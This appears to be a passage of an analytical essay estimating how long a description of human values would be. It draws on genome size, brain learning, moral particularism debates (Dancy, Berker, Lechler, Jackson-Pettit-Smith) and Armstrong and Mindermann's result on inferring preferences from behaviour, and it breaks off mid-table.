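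Evolution gives a reason to expect humans to have many separate goals. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky notes that natural selection favours genes by one criterion, the number of copies they leave. An animal that cared only about reproduction would have to work out which actions lead to it, and early brains could not have known that eating sugary food in autumn leads to offspring the following summer. They instead evolved rewards for things that tended to go along with reproduction, such as sweetness, sex, status and helping relatives. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue those rewards. Yudkowsky writes that one goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". This is why people use contraception, and why they enjoy chocolate even when it harms them.

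This explains how a simple process can produce complicated wants, and it gives us less reason to expect a single principle behind them. But it doesn't establish how long a description of them would be, because the thousand is a figure of speech and one shard could be as simple to describe as a liking for sugar. The argument is also about what people want now. On reflection, they might disown some of these wants, as many smokers do with their craving for cigarettes, and what remained could be simpler.

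Yudkowsky's counting argument is a more general reason to expect every simple principle to fail. At most $2^L$ programs have $L$ bits or fewer, and each outputs a single string. There are $2^{8000}$ strings of 1,000 bytes, so at most one in 1,024 has a program even ten bits shorter than the string itself. For a saving of ten bytes, the proportion falls to one in $2^{80}$, or about one in $10^{24}$. (The Arbital entry uses the figure of 1,024 for ten bytes, which understates its own case.)

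The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to strings drawn at random with every string equally likely. Books, photographs and legal codes are not drawn this way, and ordinary software compresses them. The no-free-lunch theorems rest on the same assumption, which Goldblum and colleagues showed to be false for most of the datasets they compressed. If the 1,000 bytes are already the shortest specification, they are incompressible by definition and the counting adds nothing. If instead someone wrote them down, they are not a random draw, and the counting can't show how much shorter they could be.

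The counting argument gives little reason to presume that human values are complex. It relies on simple values being a tiny minority of all possible values, but simple things are common in the world, even though they are rare among possible strings, because simple processes produce many of them. Whether human values are simple depends on the process that produced them. The evolutionary argument is much stronger because it at least describes that process.

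### What the genome can hold

The size of the genome sets an upper limit on the description length of the part of human values that people inherit. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each takes two bits because there are four possibilities. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* rounds this to 6 billion bits and compares it to the contents of an old compact disc.

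The essay *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* uses the genome to set an upper limit on the description length of human values. Given the genomes of humans and of enough crops to feed them, some basic biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth, an immensely powerful computer could simulate human societies and study what their members care about. The essay estimates this starting data at about ten gigabytes, or possibly a tenth or even a hundredth of that, since much of the DNA probably has little effect and some of the rest could be predicted from the fact that it belongs to a viable intelligent species.

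In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the genome is a program, and cells and their surroundings are the machine that runs it. A description from scratch must also include the machine, which is why the essay's description needs more than 775 megabytes. The limit also assumes unlimited computing power, as did the program that re-runs evolution, so the shortest usable description could be much longer.

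Most of the genome has nothing to do with motivation, and several people have looked for a tighter figure. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to prove that no more than about 25 megabytes of the genome could be meaningful. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one child in eight, which supplies at most three bits of information per generation, while mutation destroys information. Simulations did not support the calculation. In one by the programmer Wei Dai, the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if this were true in general, the entire genome could be meaningful.

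The number of genes is a rougher guide to this length. A commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* argues that the total of about 25,000 genes is important evidence of how many specific features of the brain and body the genome can encode, such as an innate connection that makes a malnourished body burn less energy on keeping warm. But a gene count doesn't translate into bits, and this example concerns body heat rather than values.

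In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested a much smaller figure for the motivational part. If each innate reward takes about one line of code, a thousand lines might be enough. At 50 characters a line, that is 50 kilobytes. Marblestone, a former neuroscience researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that the innate rewards could have a compact description, but he didn't know how many DNA bases they occupy.

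Marblestone was drawing on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a large part that learns and a smaller part that supplies innate drives and reflexes. In *New version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes places these drives mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come from them directly or indirectly.

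Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, found support for this division in recent maps of the mouse brain. The maps identify thousands of distinct cell populations, with the greatest variety in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons, but it mostly repeats the same few types. Chen and Macosko compare the innate part to tax software, in which programmers have to write out each special case. Even swallowing requires dozens of head muscles to contract in sequence and in time with breathing. If they are right, a human's reward function is very unlikely to fit on one line. But nobody can convert a number of cell types into a number of bits, and much of the variety serves tasks like swallowing rather than values.

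### What learning and culture add

None of these figures covers what people learn. An adult's values develop from the genome and experience together, which gives a limit of the form

$$K(\text{adult's values}) \le K(\text{genome}) + K(\text{experience}) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the physics and biochemistry, and experience includes accidents of development. The second term could be far larger than the first.

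Human values may come largely from learning. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* argues that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. People learn the concept of death, and it probably doesn't end up in a predictable place in the brain, so the genome can't specify where to attach the fear. The essay compares this to the difficulty of scanning a trained neural network for its concept of a tree.

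In Byrnes's solution, the innate rule can stay short because learned concepts supply the detail. Marblestone gave Patel the example of spiders. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark skitters toward them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch and can use anything the person knows as a clue, including the word "spider". The sentence "there's a spider on your back" is then frightening, although no gene refers to the word. In the same way, people can feel ashamed in front of an expert in a field that did not exist when shame evolved.

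For the same reason, a short reward function doesn't imply that the values learned from it have a short description. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* argues that human goals pass through a narrow channel in the brain, so that a few numbers capture most of what drives behaviour. The essay calculates that a standard method for inferring goals from behaviour would need at least 20 billion demonstrations if values were complex, and about 200 times fewer if they had only a few dimensions. A commenter objected that the length of the reward function is a poor limit on the length of the learned values, because a mind also learns from its experience, which has a very long description. Values with few dimensions can also have a long description. For example, a language model may represent elephants by a single direction among its internal numbers, but a number giving the position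 along that direction would not explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them.

The number of connections in the brain measures its storage, not how much experience adds, because a short rule can set a great many connections. *Lost in translation* gives a common estimate of $10^{14}$ bits for the brain before birth, at one bit per synapse. This is 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the genome. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* points out that its genome has room to specify every synapse. A list of them would take some 16 kilobytes. Larger brains have far too many connections for their genomes to list, so those genomes have to rely on rules.

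Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how well such rules can work. They compressed artificial neural networks into descriptions that, like a genome, generate the connections. For several standard designs, the description was several orders of magnitude smaller than the network, yet the networks it produced could perform almost as well before any training as fully trained ones. The tasks were standard machine-learning tests, so the result can't be used to estimate the description length of moral judgement. But it shows that the number of connections can greatly overstate the description length of an ability.

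Language could add roughly 180 megabytes, less than a quarter of the genome's size. This estimate assumes that a person hears or reads 20,000 words a day for 20 years, or about 146 million words, and that each word compresses to ten bits. Only part of that language concerns what matters in life. The total depends much more on whose values the description covers. If each of eight billion people differed from a common pattern in ways that took one kilobyte to describe, describing all the differences would take eight terabytes. A system that served one person would need only the common pattern and that person's kilobyte.

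*Kolomogorov complexity of human values* estimates how much a capable outsider would have to read to look after people. It starts with zookeeping, and guesses that ten volumes on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine, each a thousand pages long, would be enough for one species. That is around 100 megabytes of text, and the essay guesses that raising a child would take about the same amount. Its high estimate is 100 large books on each of 100 subjects, from medicine to ecology, which would take up between 100 gigabytes and a terabyte.

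This range is for a much lower standard than exact agreement. At the low end, the machine would treat people about as well as a zoo treats its animals, and would then improve by listening to people's complaints. The essay also assumes the machine has a language model, which it doesn't count toward the length. A model that had already learned what is in the books could need only a list of the trustworthy ones, so even 100 megabytes may be far too high for such a machine.

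Existing models give another upper bound on the length of a roughly accurate description. A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* notes that a model with eight billion parameters, stored at one byte each, already contains a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness. That approximation therefore fits into eight gigabytes, along with everything else the model has learned. How good the approximation is depends on the cases people use to test it.

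### Complex values and complex outcomes

The description length of a set of values is also different from the complexity of the world they would lead to. A person might care about friends, music, good food and quiet, and also want as many happy beings to exist as possible. In an ordinary life this last wish makes little difference. But if the person had the resources of a galaxy, the friends, concerts and meals would use a negligible share, and almost everything would go to the one wish that has no upper limit. The resulting world could be very uniform even though the person's values were as complicated as anyone else's.

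Wei Dai, who ran the genome simulation, drew attention to the possibility that only a few human values keep growing with the available resources. A machine that pursued just those might achieve almost everything people want, and its goals would be much easier to specify. This plan depends on total value being the sum of the separate values. If a large population is worth little without friendship, friendship multiplies the value of everything else, and a specification that omits it could lose nearly all of the value.

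Simple values can likewise lead to elaborate results. A machine that only wanted to compute digits of pi might build mines, factories and spacecraft. The connection between the two lengths runs in one direction. Suppose that $S$ is a finite set of possible outcomes and $u$ is the function that scores them. A program can go through the whole set and return the outcome with the highest score, so

$$K(\text{best outcome}) \le K(u) + K(S) + c.$$

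The shortest description of the best outcome is hardly longer than the descriptions of the values and the set of possibilities combined, however intricate that outcome looks. But the values can take far longer to describe than the best outcome, because a very long scoring function can give its highest score to a very simple outcome. A wish for a rich and varied future is therefore weak evidence that the values behind it have a long description.

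### Short descriptions that point at people

The phrase "what these people would want on reflection" takes 42 bytes. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a more careful version of the same idea. An AI following it would do what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought for longer and had become more like the people they wished to be. It is one of the "meta" solutions that the complexity-of-value thesis does not rule out.

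The phrase is short because it refers to people who already exist. In terms of conditional complexity, its length is measured for a machine that already has access to those people and has the concepts of wanting and reflecting. Without access to the people, the description would also have to include at least everything about them that affects their conclusions.

Defining human values by what people would conclude after reflection also leaves many choices open, such as whose reflection counts, how long it lasts, which arguments people hear first and whether they may change their own characters along the way. These choices could greatly affect the result. For example, a person who begins with a strong feeling that morality must be simple may discard one value after another, while another person may begin by protecting all of them. Twenty yes-or-no choices add only 20 bits to the description,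 but they distinguish about a million procedures. Labelled examples can't easily settle these choices, because nobody has observed what people would conclude after such reflection. The Arbital page lists the problem as unsolved and says that no simple rule is known for getting from observations of humans to their true values.

Even a complete specification might take too long to evaluate. *On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) illustrates this with a salad bar. Suppose a customer can judge any combination of ingredients instantly, but good ingredients can taste terrible together. "The tastiest salad" is a very short description, but to be sure of finding that salad, the customer has to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients would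 take 13 days, and 100 would take about 40 trillion years.

Stenseke examined problems from three families of moral theory, which judge acts by their consequences, by duties and rules, or by the character of the person acting. Most of the problems were intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve them grows too fast with their size, and some were impossible for any algorithm to solve in general. The sources of difficulty include planning several actions at once, working out uncertain causes and anticipating what other agents will do. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that real ones have to use an answer they can find in time instead of the best one.

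These results are about finding the best possible answer in the worst case. People face the same problems and often act decently without solving them exactly, and a machine could do the same. The results also don't make the description of human values any longer. A machine could know precisely which of two outcomes is better and still be unable to find the best one. The difficulty is more serious for coherent extrapolated volition, because the machine has to approximate the reflection before it knows which outcomes are better. Nobody has shown how accurate a feasible approximation would be.

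### The estimates side by side

The number of examples needed under the Occam bound depends heavily on which estimate is used. With an error of 5% and a rule that fits perfectly, a 50-kilobyte description would require about 5.5 million examples, and a 775-megabyte one about 86 billion. Neither number is a forecast for human values, because the innate rewards leave out what people learn and no learner could search through possible genomes.

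| Estimate | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| "What these people would want on reflection" | 42 bytes | A reference to people, for a machine that has access to them; many choices left open |
| Frankena's list | 600 bytes | Names of ends, for a reader who already has the concepts |
| Yudkowsky's "worthwhile happiness" | 1,000 bytes | An invented figure for an exact specification of one value |
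| A thousand lines of reward code, suggested by Patel | 50 kilobytes | Innate rewards only, without the learning that builds on them |
| Yudkowsky's limit on the genome | 25 megabytes | Meaningful genetic information of every kind; simulations did not support it |
| Reading list in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* | 100 megabytes to 1 terabyte | Knowledge for looking after people passably well, given a language model |
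| Human genome | 775 megabytes | Everything inherited, given the biochemistry and unlimited computing power |
| Model with eight billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | A rough approximation of goodness, plus everything else the model has learned |
| Synapses before birth, from *Lost in translation* | 12.5 terabytes | Storage in one brain at one bit per synapse, not its shortest description |

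## Whether moral judgement can be put into finitely many principles

All of these estimates, from 42 bytes to 12.5 terabytes, assume that human values have a finite description. Some moral philosophers argue that right and wrong cannot be finitely described. If the same were true of the judgements that a machine has to learn, no program could express the exact rule, so no number of examples would let the machine find it.

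### Reasons that change sides

Generalists hold that principles give us the best understanding of morality, and particularists deny it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the leading generalists of the past defended generalism indirectly, by arguing for specific theories such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by the happiness they produce. W. D. Ross took a more moderate position in 1930. He listed seven basic duties, including keeping promises and improving oneself. He thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, but that no general rule determines which duty matters more when duties conflict, so people have to judge each case individually.

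Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks that Ross conceded too much to principles. Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another. For example, the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its funniness may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. In other company, its funniness could be a reason to keep quiet. Dancy and others have names for the features that produce such changes. A defeater cancels a reason, an enabler must be present for the reason to count, and intensifiers and attenuators make it stronger or weaker.

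In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Dancy argues that reasons of every kind vary in this way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy sees no cause to think moral reasons work differently. Even having promised to do something can fail to be a reason to do it, for example if someone has already promised not to keep their next three promises.

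A generalist can respond by adding clauses, and might say that a promise is a reason only if the promised act is not immoral and nobody forced the person to promise. Dancy replies that the expanded statement is no longer a reason. The promise counts in favour of the act, while the absence of force merely allows it to count, so the generalist has only guaranteed that the statement contains a reason somewhere. This distinction matters for explaining why an act is right, but not for description length, because a clause takes up bits whether it states a reason or a condition that enables one.

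Generalists can also claim that only some reasons must count the same way in every case. A father may have a duty to go to London today because he promised his son a visit. On Ross's view, this duty comes from the general duty to keep promises, and the father would not have it without the promise. Given the facts, a machine would need only the general duty. The philosopher Roger Crisp proposes the virtues as reasons that stay the same, so that being considerate would always count in an act's favour. Dancy objects that wiping a torturer's brow is considerate but that this does not make the act any better.

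According to John McDowell, whose work influenced Dancy, good people don't work out what to do from universal principles. They know it because of their character, which includes having learned to see situations in a particular light. Generalists point out that a fluent speaker can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well follow rules. So how people reach their verdicts doesn't settle whether a finite rule could generate them.

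### Berker's version of the claim

In *Particular Reasons*, Selim Berker (2007) turns particularism into a claim about a mathematical function. He describes a three-level framework that he thinks particularists share with many of their opponents. The non-moral facts about the available acts form the bottom level. These facts produce reasons, each with a direction (for or against) and a weight, and the reasons determine which acts are right. Berker calls the step from all the reasons in a situation to the verdicts the "combinatorial function".

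Holism concerns the step from facts to reasons. Berker takes particularists to make the further claim that the combinatorial function, which takes us from reasons to verdicts, is "not finitely expressible". On this reading, no finite formula gives the right verdict in every possible situation, whether it adds up the weights or does something more complicated.

Berker doesn't discuss programs or bits, but his claim is close to saying that the function has no finite Kolmogorov complexity. This could be true only if there are infinitely many possible cases, because a program could simply list the verdicts for any finite set. Programs can be numbered, shortest first, but Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no numbered list includes every way of assigning yes or no to infinitely many cases. Some assignments therefore have no program, and in fact almost all of them have none. This is the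 infinite version of Yudkowsky's counting argument, and it has the same weakness, since nobody has shown that morality resembles an assignment picked at random.

A generalist could be right that a finite principle defines rightness, but there may still be no program that can apply it correctly in every case. For example, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop takes one line to state, yet Alan Turing proved that no program can answer it correctly in every case. Similarly, no algorithm can solve some of the moral problems that Stenseke studied.

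Both sides of the debate accept that some exceptionless generalisation exists. Most participants believe that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, a relation philosophers call supervenience. A complete description of a situation's non-moral facts therefore fixes the verdict, and in theory every such description could be paired with its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that the resulting list is not a principle, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. In terms of description length the list is a lookup table, and the important question for a machine is how much shorter a rule can be.

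### Whether the claim is coherent

Berker doubts that particularists can hold both halves of their view, because the two halves together leave the word "reason" without a clear meaning. He compares reasons to forces in physics. If the pull of one particle on another depended on every other particle, and no formula related the separate pulls to the total, saying that one particle pulls another to the left would tell us almost nothing.

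A reason might be defined as a feature that would decide the matter if it were the only relevant one, but then it would count the same way everywhere, contrary to holism. It might instead be defined as a feature whose removal would make the act less right. Holism rules this out too, because removing one feature can change how all the others count. Dancy prefers to define a reason as something that contributes to an act's being right. Berker replies that this makes sense only if a reason in favour always raises the total and a reason against always lowers it. He calls functions with this property quasi-additive.

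Suppose one reason for an act has weight $5$ and one reason against it has weight $-3$. If the function adds the weights, the total is $5 - 3 = 2$. If it cubes the second weight first, the total is $5 + (-3)^3 = -22$, so the reason against still lowers it. But if it squares the second weight, the total is $5 + (-3)^2 = 14$, which is higher than if the reason against had been absent. Most possible functions behave erratically in this way. Berker asks how particularists could know that the true function is quasi-additive when they insist that nobody can write it down.

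Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, answers with an example. Suppose that in some situations the total is the sum of the weights, that in others the reasons against count double, and that no finite rule specifies which situations are which. Every reason still moves the total in its own direction in every case, so the function is quasi-additive even though no formula expresses it. Lechler adds that particularists may not need to know the whole function, because they can check how reasons work in the cases they have considered and treat this as evidence about the rest.

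Dancy himself says that a reason against an act can sometimes strengthen the case for it, which seems to be what Berker forbids. Lechler explains this with the example of a bar that has live music, which we like, but bad musicians. We then learn that they play folk music, which we don't much care for. This counts against the bar, but it also makes the bad playing easier to bear. In invented numbers, the live music counts 2 in favour and the bad playing 6 against, for a total of −4. Once we know it is folk music, the bad playing counts only 2 against and the folk music 1 against, so the total rises to −1. Lechler distinguishes the folk music's direct contribution, which is negative, as a reason against should be, from its indirect effect on another reason.

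I think Lechler shows that the particularist view is coherent. But her example also shows that a learner may do well even if moral judgement can't be put into finitely many principles. If the only thing no formula can capture is whether the reasons against count double, one extra bit per situation settles the verdict. A machine that always used the plain sum would go wrong only where doubling changes the result. Aristotle, whom particularists often cite as a forerunner, said that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. A rule that holds in 95% of cases can't serve as an exceptionless principle, but it would still greatly shorten a long record of verdicts.

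Berker suggests that particularists might do better to stop talking about separate reasons and say only that the whole situation determines what is right. They would then lose their main argument, which starts from how reasons behave. He suspects that nobody could establish this version of the view even if it were true. Large Kolmogorov complexity is likewise impossible to verify.

### Learning "right" from finitely many cases

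In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue directly for a finite pattern. People form moral judgements in response to descriptions, which they illustrate with a broken promise. We hear about it and think the act was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that it also led to many more deaths. People learned to use the word "right" from a limited number of such cases, and they can apply it to cases they have never met. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that right acts must have something in common that people have picked up, even if it is enormously complex.

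This conclusion contradicts the shapelessness thesis, that the acts we correctly call right share no pattern in non-moral terms. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the thesis against Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. One motive for the thesis comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on games. Some games resemble each other in one respect and some in another, but no single feature seems to run through them all. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that the games would still share the disjunctive feature of having F1 or F2 or F3.

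Tsu considers the objection that this is a trick, because any collection has a common feature if "being one of these four things" counts. He allows that a disjunction of features is less trivial than a list of games. Description length makes the difference precise, although neither side puts it this way. A list grows with every new game and can't be used to classify a game that isn't on it, while the disjunction stays the same length however many games it covers. If people can classify new games, they must have something more like the disjunction than the list.

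Tsu also raises a challenge from the philosopher Jay Garfield. If people learn the common pattern, it has to be short and clear enough for them to learn, but nobody has managed to write down a convincing one, even for games. Tsu says that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have yet to explain how people could grasp a complex pattern that they can't express, and that until they do, we may remain sceptical.

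I find this challenge weaker than it was in 2012. Language models can now apply the word "game" to new examples, and nobody can write the rule they use on a page. A finite learner can therefore pick up a pattern that is neither short nor clear, though people may not learn in the same way. So failed attempts to state a rule are poor evidence that there isn't one.

### Prototypes and networks

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, accepts that people acquire moral concepts from examples, but denies that the examples must be similar in a way that only a generalist could accept. He draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, in which people classify a new thing by how closely it resembles typical members of a category, so a robin is a clearer example of a bird than a penguin is. Someone could learn the concept of cruelty this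 way from clear cases, without learning a feature that all cruel acts share.

In his encyclopedia entry, Dancy goes further and says that moral knowledge needs no limited set of central cases either. He compares it to knowing the word "and", which joins statements in most sentences but does something else in "two and two make four" or "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker understands all of these uses. Dancy thinks experience teaches people what sort of difference a feature can make, but they still have to check whether it makes that difference in each new case.

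Moral judgement based on prototypes may well need no principles, but it still has a finite description. Suppose a person remembers 50 typical cases, each with 20 yes-or-no features and a verdict, and gives every new case the verdict of the closest one. The memories take 50 × 21 = 1,050 bits, and the instruction to find the closest case adds a little more. A program can carry out this procedure, even if none of its parts looks like a moral principle. The same is true of the flexible skill that Dancy describes, provided a finite brain has it. Dancy's reply successfully defends particularism about principles, but it gives no reason to think a machine would need an infinite description.

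Dancy had also suggested that neural networks might show how people reason without principles. Marcello Guarini tested the idea in 2006, in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*. He trained small networks on cases in which one person kills another or lets them die, with various motives and consequences. Without being given any principles, the networks learned to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable, including some new ones. Guarini concluded that some classification is possible without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their verdicts. The networks were tiny by today's standards and the cases very simple, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest. It did show that learning from cases without explicit rules still produces a finite object, the list of a network's weights.

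Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept holism for the sake of argument but still defend principles. They argue that moral knowledge is possible only if morality has enough of a pattern, with finitely many features that can act as reasons and finitely many enablers and defeaters that affect them in regular ways. On their view, a person with full practical wisdom, who judges reliably across all sorts of new situations, would have internalised "a finite and manageable set" of exceptionless principles that together cover all of morality.

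The learnability argument doesn't support the stronger claim that the set of principles is "manageable", and several philosophers reject that claim. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014) argues that a particularist can explain, without appealing to such a set, how someone knows that a given act is right. Other critics doubt that anyone's practical wisdom extends as far as McKeever and Ridge assume. If even wise people fail in situations that are entirely new to them, their success elsewhere doesn't require principles that cover every situation.

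### What interactions between features cost

Holism does not imply that a rule is infinite, or even long. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are prepared to accept it, and generalists have pointed out that the behaviour of enablers and defeaters might itself follow a rule. The funny remark shows how. Let $f$, $a$, $o$ and $m$ each be 1 or 0 depending on whether the remark is funny, the audience is receptive, the remark is offensive and the mood is too sombre. Then the weight of funniness could be

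$$f \cdot a \cdot (1-o) \cdot (1+m).$$

One possible principle is that a joke's funniness counts for nothing if the audience is unreceptive or the joke offends, and counts double if the mood is sombre. Dancy objects that if reasons are holistic, meaning that their force depends on context, any true principle of this sort would be a "cosmic accident". Even if he is right, an accidental pattern is as easy to compress as any other.

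How much holism adds to a description depends on how the features interact. Suppose a machine describes each case by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act breaks a promise or saves a life. There are then $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible cases. The simplest rule gives each feature a fixed weight, 20 in all, and approves an act when the weights of the features present add up to more than some threshold. Letting every pair of features interact, so that breaking a promise can count differently when the promise was forced, takes another 190 weights, one for each pair. Letting every group of three interact as well takes another 1,140.

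McKeever and Ridge's picture can have a much shorter description, because most features need not interact. Suppose each of the 20 reasons has three modifiers, each of which is another feature that enables, defeats, doubles, halves or reverses the reason. Naming the feature takes five bits and naming the effect takes three, so 60 modifiers take 480 bits. If each weight takes ten bits and the threshold takes another ten, the totals are as follows.

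| Form of the rule | What it has to state | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 20 weights and a threshold | 210 |
| Three modifiers for each reason | The same, plus 60 modifiers | 690 |
| All pairs interact | 210 weights and a threshold | 2,110 |
| All pairs and groups of three interact | 1,350 weights and a threshold | 13,510 |
| No pattern at all | A verdict for every case | 1,048,576 |

The rule with modifiers can be written in 87 bytes even when it is thoroughly holistic, meaning that every reason counts in favour in some situations and against in others. If such a rule fitted about 9,600 examples perfectly, the Occam bound would guarantee an error of at most 5%. The same guarantee takes about 3,000 examples with fixed weights and about 29,000 when all pairs interact.

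A moral rule can be as holistic as possible and still be short. Suppose an act is right exactly when an odd number of the 20 features are present. Adding any one feature then always reverses the verdict, and whether it helps or harms depends on all the others. This rule, called parity, takes one sentence to state, but it would need more than a million terms if written as a sum of weights for features, pairs, groups of three and so on. Its length depends heavily on the code used to describe it. The learner matters too, since the networks that Shaw and colleagues trained on parity never found the short solution.

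If moral verdicts were arbitrary, a learner would face the table with no pattern, which grows very fast as features are added. With 40 features instead of 20, the pairwise rule takes about a kilobyte, while the table takes 137 gigabytes. Someone who judged one case a minute for 16 hours a day would finish the 20-feature table in three years, but the 40-feature table would take more than three million years. The 40-feature table's 1.1 trillion verdicts also wouldn't fit in the genome, which holds 6.2 billion bits.

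These numbers make the learnability argument quantitative, which it was not in its original form. Real situations have far more than 40 features that could matter, and people often agree about situations that none of them has met before. They can't be looking up their answers in a patternless table, because they had no way to acquire such a table. The argument rules out arbitrary verdicts but not long rules, since a description many times longer than the pairwise rule would still be only a tiny fraction of the table's length.

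A particularist may reasonably object that the example takes the 20 features for granted. Recognizing that an act "breaks a promise" depends on knowing what a promise is, and recognizing that it "is cruel" depends on a concept that is partly moral. McDowell argued that concepts like cruelty are shapeless, meaning that someone who looked only at non-moral facts could not see what cruel acts have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a weak version of this thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" doesn't supply a non-moral pattern, though someone who knew which acts are cruel might still discover one. On the strong version, cruel acts have no non-moral pattern in common.

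The weak version is compatible with a rule that takes a long description from scratch but a short one for a machine that already has the concept of cruelty. The strong version would mean that nobody can describe cruelty in non-moral terms except by listing cases. But people learn the concept from the finitely many acts they see or hear about, and then recognise new ones. If they apply it correctly to far more cases than they could have memorised, the strong version is hard to believe for the range of cases they can handle.

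### From a finite brain to a finite rule

A simpler version of the learnability argument is that a person has a finite brain, so everything the person is disposed to say about right and wrong has a finite description. This is true given some assumptions about physics. A program could in principle simulate the brain, present it with a case and report the verdict, or the probability of each verdict if the brain's responses are partly random. The description would be no longer than the simulation and the data it needs.

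The finiteness of the brain implies very little about learning. If the description of human values were as long as the brain's estimated $10^{14}$ bits of storage, the Occam bound would require about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ examples, or some 170,000 from every person alive. Human values can be learned from a realistic amount of data only if their description is far shorter than that, and the brain's finiteness doesn't show that it is.

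The simulation would not be a moral principle either, because it would also reproduce how the person's answers change when they are tired or hungry, or when they hear two cases in a different order. Generalists want principles that explain why acts are right, so they would reject it as firmly as Dancy would. A machine that only has to predict verdicts doesn't have to explain them. Its rule can be a billion weights that nobody can interpret, and whether a readable list of principles can replace those weights is a separate, practical question. The philosophical debate is therefore mostly about whether principles can explain why acts are right, which is more than learning requires.

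The simulation could also be wrong about morality. Berker notes that the debate assumes there are moral facts, and people's dispositions may not match them. Tsu writes that experimental work raises the possibility that people have no clear moral concepts at all, "just motley dispositions to a range of incoherent moral judgments", though he points out that the experiments allow other interpretations. If people's dispositions were incoherent in this way, a program that reproduced them exactly would reproduce the incoherence too.

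Particularism is thus a much smaller obstacle to a machine that has to learn what people judge than to one that has to learn what is right. If no finite set of rules could capture moral truth, people would miss part of it too, because their brains are finite. A machine trained on their verdicts would learn their mistakes, and more verdicts from the same people would not correct them.

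## Why the simplest account of behaviour need not reveal a person's values

To avoid copying people's mistakes, a machine has to separate what a person wants from the errors they make in pursuing it, but it can't observe either directly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the machine can't separate them just by finding the simplest combination of wants and errors that accounts for what the person does, even if it knows everything the person would ever do.

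Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, from observed behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or that they choose better actions more often. Real people also make systematic errors, such as underestimating how long a task will take, so Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a machine could infer without assuming how rational the person is.

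### Planners and rewards

A policy, written $\pi$, specifies which action the person takes in every situation. A planner is a map from reward functions to policies. Given what someone wants, it returns what they would do, so it contains all their skill, ignorance and bias. A decomposition of the policy is a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ that together reproduce it:

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

In their no-free-lunch result, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

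A machine that acts without knowing the reward can do very badly. Suppose that under a reward $R$ the best course of action scores $M$, the worst scores $m$, and the machine's choice scores $V$. The machine's regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best score, is $M - V$ if the true reward is $R$ and $V - m$ if the true reward is $-R$. These add up to $M - m$, the worst possible regret under either reward, so whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under one of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. In comments published by NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, a reviewer saw little novelty in this part and thought the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

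### Cake every afternoon

Suppose Dana says every morning that she wants to diet, and eats cake every afternoon when someone offers it. Her policy includes both what she says and what she eats. Most people would say that she gives in to temptation. To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose cake gives her 2 points of immediate pleasure but takes away 5 points of health later, and her planner gives future effects only 30% of their full weight. In the morning, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future, so they count as 0.6 and 1.5, and she says she would rather not have any cake. In the afternoon, the pleasure counts as 2 and the harm still counts as 1.5, so she eats the cake.

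Other pairs fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Cake +2, harm to health −5 | Keep cake away from her |
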